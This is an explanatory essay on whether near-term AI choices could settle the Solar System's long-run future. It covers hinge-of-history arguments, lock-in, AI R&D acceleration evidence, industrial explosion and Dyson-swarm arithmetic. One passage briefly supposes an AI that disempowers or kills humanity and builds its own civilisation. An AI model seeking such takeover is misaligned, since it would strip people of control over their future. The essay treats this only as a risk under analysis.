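# Does the Future of Intelligent Life in the Solar System Depend on Choices Made in the Next Few Years?

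## What the claim says and what must be true for it to hold

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that people alive today could settle what happens in the Solar System for millions of years. Their reasoning starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. With AGI, companies and governments could automate research, then factories and mines. Automated factories could build more of themselves, first on Earth and later among the asteroids, and could eventually surround the Sun with enough solar collectors to capture much of its light. Depending on which people or AI systems controlled all this, the Solar System might end up under one government or many, and its inhabitants might be biological people, minds that run on computers, or machines that feel nothing. If that arrangement held, the choices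 that led to it would have longer-lasting effects than any political decision so far.

The claim belongs mostly to longtermism, the view that making the very long-run future go well should be a priority today. The claim's main defenders assign it a probability and do not treat it as settled.

### Three claims under one name

"The next few years could be the most important in history" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

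The claim may mean only that a great deal is about to happen, or it may also mean that people living now have a chance to affect huge numbers of people to come. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has the stronger meaning in mind. In his overview of Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he writes that he doesn't "just mean that significant events are going to occur".

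The coming decades could bring dramatic change without altering the far future. *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists several views that would imply this, including that humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, that evolution will push spacefaring life towards whatever reproduces best, and that moral reflection will lead intelligent beings to the same goal wherever they start. The paper argues instead that AGI would let people stabilise many features of society for millions of years, and that these features could take many different forms, with early events determining which. It argues only that such stability is feasible. It leaves open whether more than a few people would ever build an institution they could not later revise, and whether most people would come to similar values after enough thought.

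An outcome can also be open when nobody is able to steer it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the whole future of the human race but no way of knowing it. He calls that moment pivotal but not influential, because influence in his sense depends on what a person could know at the time. Steering is the hardest of the three to establish. Karnofsky himself says that many possible actions could make matters better or worse, and that it is hard to tell which. Yet anyone who says that choices in the next few years decide the Solar System's future, and that we should therefore choose carefully, must also hold that people can steer that future, which requires it to be open.

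### From centuries to years

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he called this period "the hinge of history" and again said it would last a few centuries. If humanity acted wisely for that long, he wrote, it would survive and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. As MacAskill points out, Parfit asserted the period's importance in print without arguing for it. He gave one argument in a 2015 talk at Oxford, which was that a large asteroid or another disaster could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and that the danger falls once people have spread out.

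Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) shifted the focus from survival to control, and from a period of centuries to a single invention. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. Its goals would then determine how every resource humanity could ever reach was used. He thought there was a fairly sizeable chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by the middle of this century. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) returned to Parfit's worry. MacAskill reads it as a detailed statement of the "Time of Perils" view, which holds that humanity faces unusually high extinction risk until its wisdom catches up with its technology or it settles other planets. The EA Forum's *Hinge of history* entry lists Parfit, Ord and Karnofsky as explicit supporters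 of the view that we live at the hinge of history, and describes that view as "arguably implicit" in Bostrom's work.

Karnofsky shortened the period to a century in 2021. In Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series: roadmap*, he put the chance of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that automates scientific and technological progress, above 10% by 2036, at about 50% by 2060 and at about two-thirds by 2100. He then distinguished two senses of the phrase in Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. This could be the most important century for humanity, because it is the last chance humans have to shape a world they will no longer run. It could also be the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because stable civilisations with fixed values go on to fill it. If transformative AI arrives this century, he gives the first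 at least a 50% chance and the second at least 25%. Multiplying by his two-thirds chance of AI by 2100 yields roughly one in three for the first and one in six for the second, which is the only one that covers a lasting outcome.

Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to navigate rapid AI progress. In its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They calculate that at ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill had concluded in 2020 that the hinge claim was quite unlikely to be true, but in 2025 the 80,000 Hours podcast headed a segment of its interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

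In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, spoke of the "great consequence" of how humanity acts over the next year, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Both were talking about loss of control over AI, not about the Solar System.

The period has shortened almost entirely because forecasts now have AI arriving earlier and advancing faster afterwards. The arguments about whether an outcome would last contribute little, since they are no stronger for a period of three years than for one of a hundred. Karnofsky had half expected this pattern. He wrote that if change keeps speeding up, bacteria could have called theirs the most important five-billion-year period and the first complex animals the most important eon, while digital people around 2080 might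 speak of the most important decade and their successors of the most important day. He added that "they could all be right!" This is a reason for some caution, because even if the next few years are decisive, a later period of a few weeks could be more decisive.

### Contingency, path dependence, washing out and lock-in

Contingency is how easily an outcome could have gone another way. It is high when a cup final goes to penalties and very low when a professional side plays a school team.

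An outcome is path dependent if it would have been different had earlier events gone differently. For example, a street may still bend because farmers once walked their cattle around a pond that is now gone.

An action's effects can also fade until the long run is the same as it would have been without the action. Longtermists call this washing out. For example, a train that leaves ten minutes late can make up the time and arrive on schedule. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes washing out as one of the most common objections to working on a better far future.

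Writers use two definitions of lock-in. One is based on how hard it is to go back. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a strict form of path dependence in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds, following the political scientist Paul Pierson, that lock-in often depends less on which technology was best than on sunk costs, routines and the difficulty of coordinating a switch. Ord similarly defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change".

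Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty instead. On their definition, a feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

Pouring the foundations of a house is an everyday example. It leaves only a few of the many floor plans that were possible before, although the wallpaper is still undecided and the owner could pay to have the concrete dug up.

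They prefer this version partly because of cases in which people could change things but never will. A ruling group and the successors it designs may be able to reform their society but have no wish to. It is unclear whether this counts as lock-in under the older definition, but it clearly does under theirs. MacAskill adds the case of either the United States or China coming to dominate the world after superintelligence. The system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but the long-run future could still be better or worse because of which country it was.

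The definition has drawbacks. It puts a ruler's rash decision in the same class as the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument, a problem acknowledged in its source. It also draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, since "notable" and "significantly" are matters of degree. Forethought responds by making persistent path dependence the central idea. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and foreseeably changes how good we should expect that future to be.

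### The five links

For the Solar System, those conditions need two more in front of them, about timing. The claim holds only if all five of these are true:

1. AI transforms research and industry soon.
2. Industry spreads from Earth through the Solar System soon after.
3. Different outcomes are possible there.
4. The outcome that arrives lasts.
5. Decisions made now affect which outcome occurs, in a direction people can foresee.

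The claim fails if any one of these conditions is false. If AI doesn't transform industry until 2090, the next few years are mostly too early to matter. If industry stays on Earth, the other planets stay as they are. If every choice leads to the same outcome, it makes no difference which one we make, and if the outcome lasts only a few centuries, the choice has no lasting effect. If nobody can tell which decisions help, we can't deliberately improve the outcome any more than the hunter-gatherer could.

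The odds therefore fall quickly along the chain. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 33%. That may be enough to justify acting when the stakes are this large, but not enough to predict that the claim is true. MacAskill's own estimate is also moderate. He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between the better and worse futures that are still possible, to shrink by about a third this century. He thinks most of that reduction will come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover. On his numbers, about two-thirds of the spread would remain in 2100, and his estimate covers a much longer period than "the next few years".

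In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky argues that even if we don't assume the outcome will last, we would still have the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them. That is serious in itself, but it is a smaller claim than one about millions of years.

Extinction is the simplest case of a lasting effect, because no institution has to enforce it and no ruler has to keep wanting it. Finnveden and his co-authors use it as their first example of a lock-in event, and many longtermists have treated it as the one exception to the tendency of effects to wash out over time. MacAskill thinks the exception is less clear than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation above 50%. If no species on Earth did, he thinks there is still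 about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. On these estimates, preventing human extinction would mostly affect which intelligent beings live here, and would have less effect on whether any do.

AI takeover raises the same issue more sharply, because an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. To call that a long-term loss, we have to judge the AI's civilisation worse than ours. But anyone who makes that comparison has little reason to refuse to compare two human-run futures, and so has already accepted that events this century can change how good the far future is as well as whether there is one.

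### Why the Solar System

Most of this literature is about a larger scale than the Solar System. Karnofsky's *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* is about the whole galaxy over tens of billions of years. The Solar System is easier to analyze, mainly because it has one dominant source of energy and matter. The Sun makes up 99.8% of its mass, and Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that an industry that captured most of the rest would have roughly a billion times the energy that sunlight now brings to Earth.

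Distance also matters, because a single government could plausibly follow events across the Solar System but not across several stars. Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest star. Settlers would also reach the rest of the Solar System before they reached other stars. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, describes three stages in which one actor might gain control, first of Earth, then of the Sun's energy if no one has won Earth, and then of the galaxy if no one has won either. The author expects the first two stages to matter most. If one actor has already won control of Earth, though, the contest for the Sun never takes place, and the outcome on Earth determines the future of the Solar System.

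The effects would also extend beyond the Solar System. MacAskill points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside it, but anyone going to reach them would have to set out from within it. He and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun emits enough energy in less than a minute to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for each reachable galaxy, to 99% of the speed of light. Whoever controlled that output would therefore be well placed to decide what left the Solar System.

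## How soon AI could transform research and the economy

"The next few years" can refer to when AGI arrives, when the decisive choices are made, or when the final outcome for the Solar System is settled. These may happen at different times. For example, AGI could arrive in 2029, but governments might not make one of the biggest choices, how to divide up the asteroids, until 2045. An important choice could also come early, such as a treaty signed in 2028 that made a fair division more likely but left the outcome open for decades.

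Evidence about the speed of AI progress mainly helps estimate when AGI will arrive. It bears indirectly on when choices must be made, because anyone who wants to shape AGI has to act before or during its arrival. This evidence alone can't show that the outcome will be settled soon, since that also depends on how fast industry spreads and whether any outcome would last.

### How AI research could speed itself up

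An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that begins once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Companies improve their models by using more computing power and by finding better algorithms, training data and methods. People still direct the second kind of work. Once AI could do it alone, a company could run thousands of AI researchers day and night. Their discoveries would make the next models smarter or let them run on less computing power. The same chips could then support more or better AI researchers, who would make further discoveries without needing new factories.

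The loop could also slow down. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the first AI researchers double the performance of their successors, but those successors improve the next generation only 1.5-fold, and progress soon slows. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think data from several software fields show that it generally does, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. They also think there is plenty of room for improvement, since on some measures language models need around 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

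### A century in a decade

Their estimate of a century of technological progress in ten years doesn't depend on that loop. It starts with AI research effort, which they measure as the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. When they wrote in 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives about 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort, compared with about 4% for human research effort.

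While AI's contribution to research is tiny, its growth hardly affects total research effort. An account holding £1 makes no difference to a millionaire, but if it grows 25-fold a year, it holds about £390,000 after four years and almost £10 million after five. Likewise, once AI research effort matches human effort, the total starts to grow at AI's pace.

The paper's conservative scenario for the decade after that point assumes that training runs stop getting bigger and that the software loop never takes off. Each year, efficiency improves 2.5-fold and computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade.

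To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that ten times the effort gives less than six times the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent −2.4 means that progress gets harder as technology advances, because people find the easy ideas first. With these values, research effort has to jump about 21-fold to make progress ten times as fast, and then grow 40% a year to maintain that pace. Over the decade, effort has to rise at least 600-fold. The conservative scenario far exceeds this and yields more than 300 years of progress.

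Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold. AI research effort would miss even that target only if it grew less than about 2.5-fold a year, so the estimate could hold despite large errors in the growth rates.

It is much more sensitive to the assumption that extra thinking keeps helping. If most of the remaining work is experiments that must happen one after another, a millionth researcher adds little. In a footnote, they try a formula in which each tenfold rise in effort adds only a fixed amount to the pace of progress. A ten-million-fold rise then makes progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". Progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, the average is about seven times today's pace, or seventy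 years of progress in ten, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

They reply that overall progress doesn't have to wait for the slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if particle physics did not, and AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments. There has been an early sign of this in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia produced the entire mathematical content of one research paper, although only 6.5% of its answers were useful in a December 2025 trial on 700 open problems.

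This reply is weaker for the Solar System, though. Even if advances in mathematics produced a high average, building a factory on an asteroid would still require progress in robotics, materials and manufacturing, where someone has to test the machines.

The estimate also includes no start date. Its decade begins when AI research effort matches human effort, or possibly a few years later if new research takes time to produce new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI was likely to match human research effort within two decades.

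### Evidence from inside the AI companies

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

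Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and with reason. People in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points, as METR noted in a May 2026 survey report.

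Even if the staff are right, a company can speed up much less than its employees do. If a project needs eight days of coding and then a two-day training run, AI that cuts the coding to an hour makes the programmer dozens of times faster. But the project still takes just over two days, so it finishes only about five times faster. The extra output may also be worth less. METR (2026) pointed out in July that AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same job, and that some of it may be low-stakes code nobody would have bothered to write before.

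METR's finding is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but not of an intelligence explosion, because staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and seldom contributes on its own. Faster progress can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique like that can speed up progress for a while without starting a loop in which AI keeps accelerating its own development.

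Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

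OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The automation is uneven, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

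AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). That share doesn't show how much faster research is going, because AI code can be wordy or of little use. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that using AI to help build its successors was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026).

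Kavukcuoglu was explaining a commercial success in an interview, so his remark is weaker evidence than METR's assessment. But companies can also understate how fast they are moving. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Most likely, AI now speeds up research at some leading companies by a factor between one and three.

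### Why the wider economy could move more slowly

Faster AI research doesn't guarantee faster growth in the rest of the economy. Economists usually discuss this question in terms of explosive growth, which *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines as world output rising at least 30% a year above its previous peak. At that rate the economy would double in under three years.

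Their main argument is that today's economy can build more machines but not more workers. If AI could do the workers' jobs, investment would increase both. Twice as many machines and AI workers would produce roughly twice the output, and some of it would pay for research that made all of them more productive. Output would then more than double, and growth would speed up. They calculate that growth would speed up even with moderately diminishing returns to machines.

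They also show that explosive growth might not require new ideas. At 2023 prices, hardware matching the brain's computing speed cost around $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, a country that saved about a fifth of its income could grow its economy by 30% a year just by adding AI workers. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

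Critics doubt that the models hold in conditions so far outside past experience. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that the returns to research would shrink towards zero as the number of AI researchers grew, so the boost would be large but temporary. The dispute depends on whether research returns measured from human history still apply when researchers cost almost nothing, and nobody has data on that. FAI still expects an intelligence explosion, but doubts that it would produce sustained growth of 30%.

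Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, thinks bottlenecks will determine how soon AI could transform research and the economy. An Illinois farmer with one combine harvester gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the US economy to a couple of per cent, because food became cheap. A growing share of spending goes to the things people still do slowly. Self-driving cars could replace every driver without getting anyone across town faster. Jones adds that physicists may have to wait years for a larger particle collider to test a theory, that new technologies need new infrastructure, and that the owners of the old infrastructure will resist.

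Davidson replied that incomes could rise a long way without much rebuilding. If AI let everyone consume as much as people who spend $1 million a year do today, average output per person would rise about a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI could also supply expert medical advice, teaching and business planning in almost any quantity, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. For services, this answers the objection about infrastructure. It is less convincing for goods, since giving everyone a millionaire's house would still require a lot of construction.

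Much of this argument is irrelevant to the future of the Solar System. If robots made steel almost free, steel would become a smaller part of GDP while the world produced far more of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore make their claim about physical production rather than GDP. Slow progress in restaurants and hospitals wouldn't stop anyone from building mines and solar collectors in space. Jones's points about experiments, infrastructure and political resistance still apply, because all three can delay the machines themselves.

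### Current forecasts

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI fully automates coding in 2027. By January 2026, the group expected this milestone in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

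The forecasts then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because the length of coding task that AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought. After METR's November report, the group moved its forecasts earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

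This is a serious forecast from people who have revised their dates in both directions, and it makes AGI within the next few years quite plausible. But it relies heavily on one assessment of one company, and the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, would support a much later date. The group also moved its dates by several years within ten months, so we can't have much confidence in any particular year it gives. A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't necessarily be AGI, since it might still be poor at law, management or running a factory.

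The condition about slowing down also matters. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, as The Indian Express reports, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that forecasts tend to leave out such conflict, and that people who expect a disruptive technology may organise against it before it arrives. If they succeeded, their choice might keep AGI from arriving in the next few years.

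## How quickly industry could spread from Earth into the Solar System

Nearly everything people have put into space came from factories on Earth. Sunlight and raw material are plentiful beyond Earth, but nobody lives there to dig, smelt or assemble anything, and astronauts need air, food, water and a way home. AGI could end this shortage of workers by designing and controlling mining machines, which would need only power and spare parts.

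The main reason to expand industry into space is energy. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of that, and humanity uses about a ten-thousandth as much as Earth receives. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would increase humanity's energy supply more than a billionfold.

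Industry would have room to grow on Earth before it had to expand into space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar collectors on less than 2% of the oceans could supply 100 times as much energy as people use now. But *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) emphasises that computers turn the energy they use into heat, and this waste heat would eventually limit growth. If people relied on fusion or fossil fuels and doubled their energy use every year, after about 13 years they would be releasing as much heat as the planet receives from the Sun. Earth would become unliveable well before that. Rapid growth would therefore eventually push industry into space, but possibly only after energy use on Earth had doubled several times.

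### Machines that build more machines

As Erdil and Besiroglu argued, an automated economy could build its own workers. In manufacturing, that would mean robots making more robots and factories. This could cause an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes three stages of industrial growth driven by AI. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example through phones with cameras. Better organisation, better instructions and an influx of former office workers could together raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the manual work. Factories could make parts for one another's machines until together they had reproduced the whole system, so no single robot would have to copy itself. In the last and most speculative stage, microscopic machines would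 do the building.

How quickly industry could spread depends mainly on its doubling time, which is how long it takes to build a second industry of the same size. US manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice the value they add each year, so they would need about two years to reproduce it. Forethought thinks that working around the clock under expert AI management could cut this to a year or less.

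Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar answer from more detailed data, the US government's records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that if robots and chips replaced the workers, the US economy could double its output about once a year, or closer to once every two years if it gave up fossil fuels. He assumes 2017 production methods and no new inventions. The first doubling would take several years because hardly any of the robot factories exist yet. For example, electricity supply would double in about four years and then again in another two.

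Some tasks might be hard to automate, but even if people still had to do one in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers.

The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. This seems right. Binder's fastest growth requires owners to reinvest almost everything, and governments to let them. His data also come from a country with air, water, roads and ports, which a factory on Mercury would lack.

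Later doublings could be much quicker. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought takes these rates as a sign of how quickly complex machines might eventually double. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes the comparison as weak evidence, since nobody knows whether it carries over to machines.

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates how quickly a power system could produce enough energy to build another one. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and yielded 10 megajoules a day would need ten days to do this. Today's silicon panels take about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder instead designs a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would roll out across the ground and replace after a year. With batteries and 1,000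 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy used to build it. Once he adds the factories and the delays in moving materials, the system could double in ten days to a month.

That limit applies only to how fast energy production could grow. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles could hold growth back more, because they have longer supply chains. His design also wouldn't work on Mercury as it stands, since the film contains a lot of carbon-based plastic and the batteries need air. Collectors orbiting the Sun wouldn't need to store power for the night, though.

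### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for industry on the scale of the Solar System comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and began with its power supply. Their answer was a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They propose building it out of Mercury, which is close to the Sun and consists mostly of metal. They make five assumptions:

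- The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors becomes usable power on the planet.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes on breaking up rock, processing it and waste.
- Each load takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable.

The first square kilometre of collectors would receive about 9 billion watts of sunlight, of which about 300 million would go into lifting material. Each kilogram takes about 9 million joules to lift, so the machines could send up around 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 billion kilograms in five years. The usable half would make roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors, which would power far more mining and so provide material for still more collectors.

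On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days. The last loads would need another five years of processing, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years. Its area would have doubled about 55 times, or once every eight months on average. At that rate, about 98% of the growth would happen in the last four years, so most of Mercury would disappear near the end.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan includes energy for refining, but no material or time for building the refineries, launchers and robots. They also assume the existence of machines that can do all this without people. They expected such technology within the next few millennia, and the much earlier dates in recent discussions come from forecasts about AI.

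Heat is a bigger problem for dismantling Mercury than the paper suggests, although it does mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core. Lifting all of Mercury's material into space would take about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and on the paper's assumptions everything else would use nine times as much. If the machines released most of the total on Mercury over four years, each square metre of ground would have to shed more than 20 times as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface. The builders would have to do most of the processing out in space or work far more slowly. They could mine many asteroids at once to spread the heat, but the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

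Nobody would need all of Mercury, however. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures allow for collectors half a millimetre thick, but they think most of each collector could be film 500 times thinner. Even a tenth of a per cent of the swarm would transform humanity's energy supply, and that much would exist ten doublings before the swarm was finished.

The six hours in the title are how long a finished swarm would need to collect enough energy to send two probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine each probe carrying a 30-gram machine that could land in another galaxy and build copies of itself. With fusion rockets to slow it down on arrival, each probe would weigh 15 tonnes. The time depends heavily on the mass of the self-copying machine. If it weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, the same launches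 would take 11,400 years of the swarm's power.

### How the doubling time sets the date

Suppose a seed industry of a million tonnes, or 10^9 kilograms, is already operating in space. Mercury has a mass of about 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, so the seed would have to double about 48 times to match that mass. A seed a thousand times lighter would need only ten more doublings.

| Doubling time | Starting from a million tonnes | Starting from a thousand tonnes |
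|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 years | 5 years |
| One year | 48 years | 58 years |
| Five years | 240 years | 290 years |

The timetable depends far more on the doubling time than on the size of the seed. Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details of their plan are not very important, because exponential growth would complete the swarm within a few cycles. That is true if the deadline is a thousand years away, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a swarm could be ready by 2060. Freitas's 500-tonne machine took 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel so slowly, and at that pace 48 doublings would take 24,000 years.

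The table also assumes that no machines break. If an industry could build a full copy of itself every year but lost a fifth of its original machines, it would end each year 1.8 times as large instead of twice as large. Reaching Mercury's mass would then take 57 years instead of 48. An industry whose machines wore out faster than it could replace them would never reach that mass.

Scarce materials could be a harder limit. Even on Earth, making enough of Binder's solar film to generate around 100 trillion watts, about five times what humanity uses now, would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine. Iodine could also come from seawater, though, and other designs might avoid caesium. An industry in space would have to find every element it needed or do without, because it couldn't import much from Earth. If just one-millionth of the mass of a Mercury-sized industry had to come from Earth,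 rockets would have to carry over 300 trillion tonnes.

The seed factory must be able to make almost every part of itself, including its computer chips. Chips are probably the hardest to make, because they require extremely pure materials and some of the most complicated machines in the world. Until somebody designs a factory that can do this away from Earth, any estimate of its doubling time is a guess.

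### Rockets and orbital data centres in 2026

The seed would still have to leave Earth by rocket. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that launching a kilogram into orbit costs roughly $1,500. At that price, launching a million-tonne seed would cost $1.5 trillion, and that would only get it to Earth orbit. If SpaceX's Starship rocket became as reusable as its smaller Falcon and brought the price down to $50 per kilogram, the launch would cost $50 billion.

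Companies' actual plans for space industry are for orbital data centres, satellites that run AI chips on solar power. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, and Pirate Wires (2026) linked the purchase to the limited energy available for AI on Earth. SpaceX had also applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. It described them as a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

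The FCC approved the plan, called Starmind, on 25 November. Heffernan (2026) reports in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* that the full constellation could run 175 billion watts of AI computing. The Sun emits about two quadrillion times as much power, so matching its output would take another 51 doublings.

Even this first step is a long way off. People have launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957. Starship carried 26 satellites into orbit on each of its flights in September and November, and SpaceX hopes to launch the first Starmind data center satellites in the third quarter of 2027, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). Starship can hold at most 60 of SpaceX's next internet satellites. If it could hold as many Starmind satellites, launching a million would take nearly 17,000 flights.

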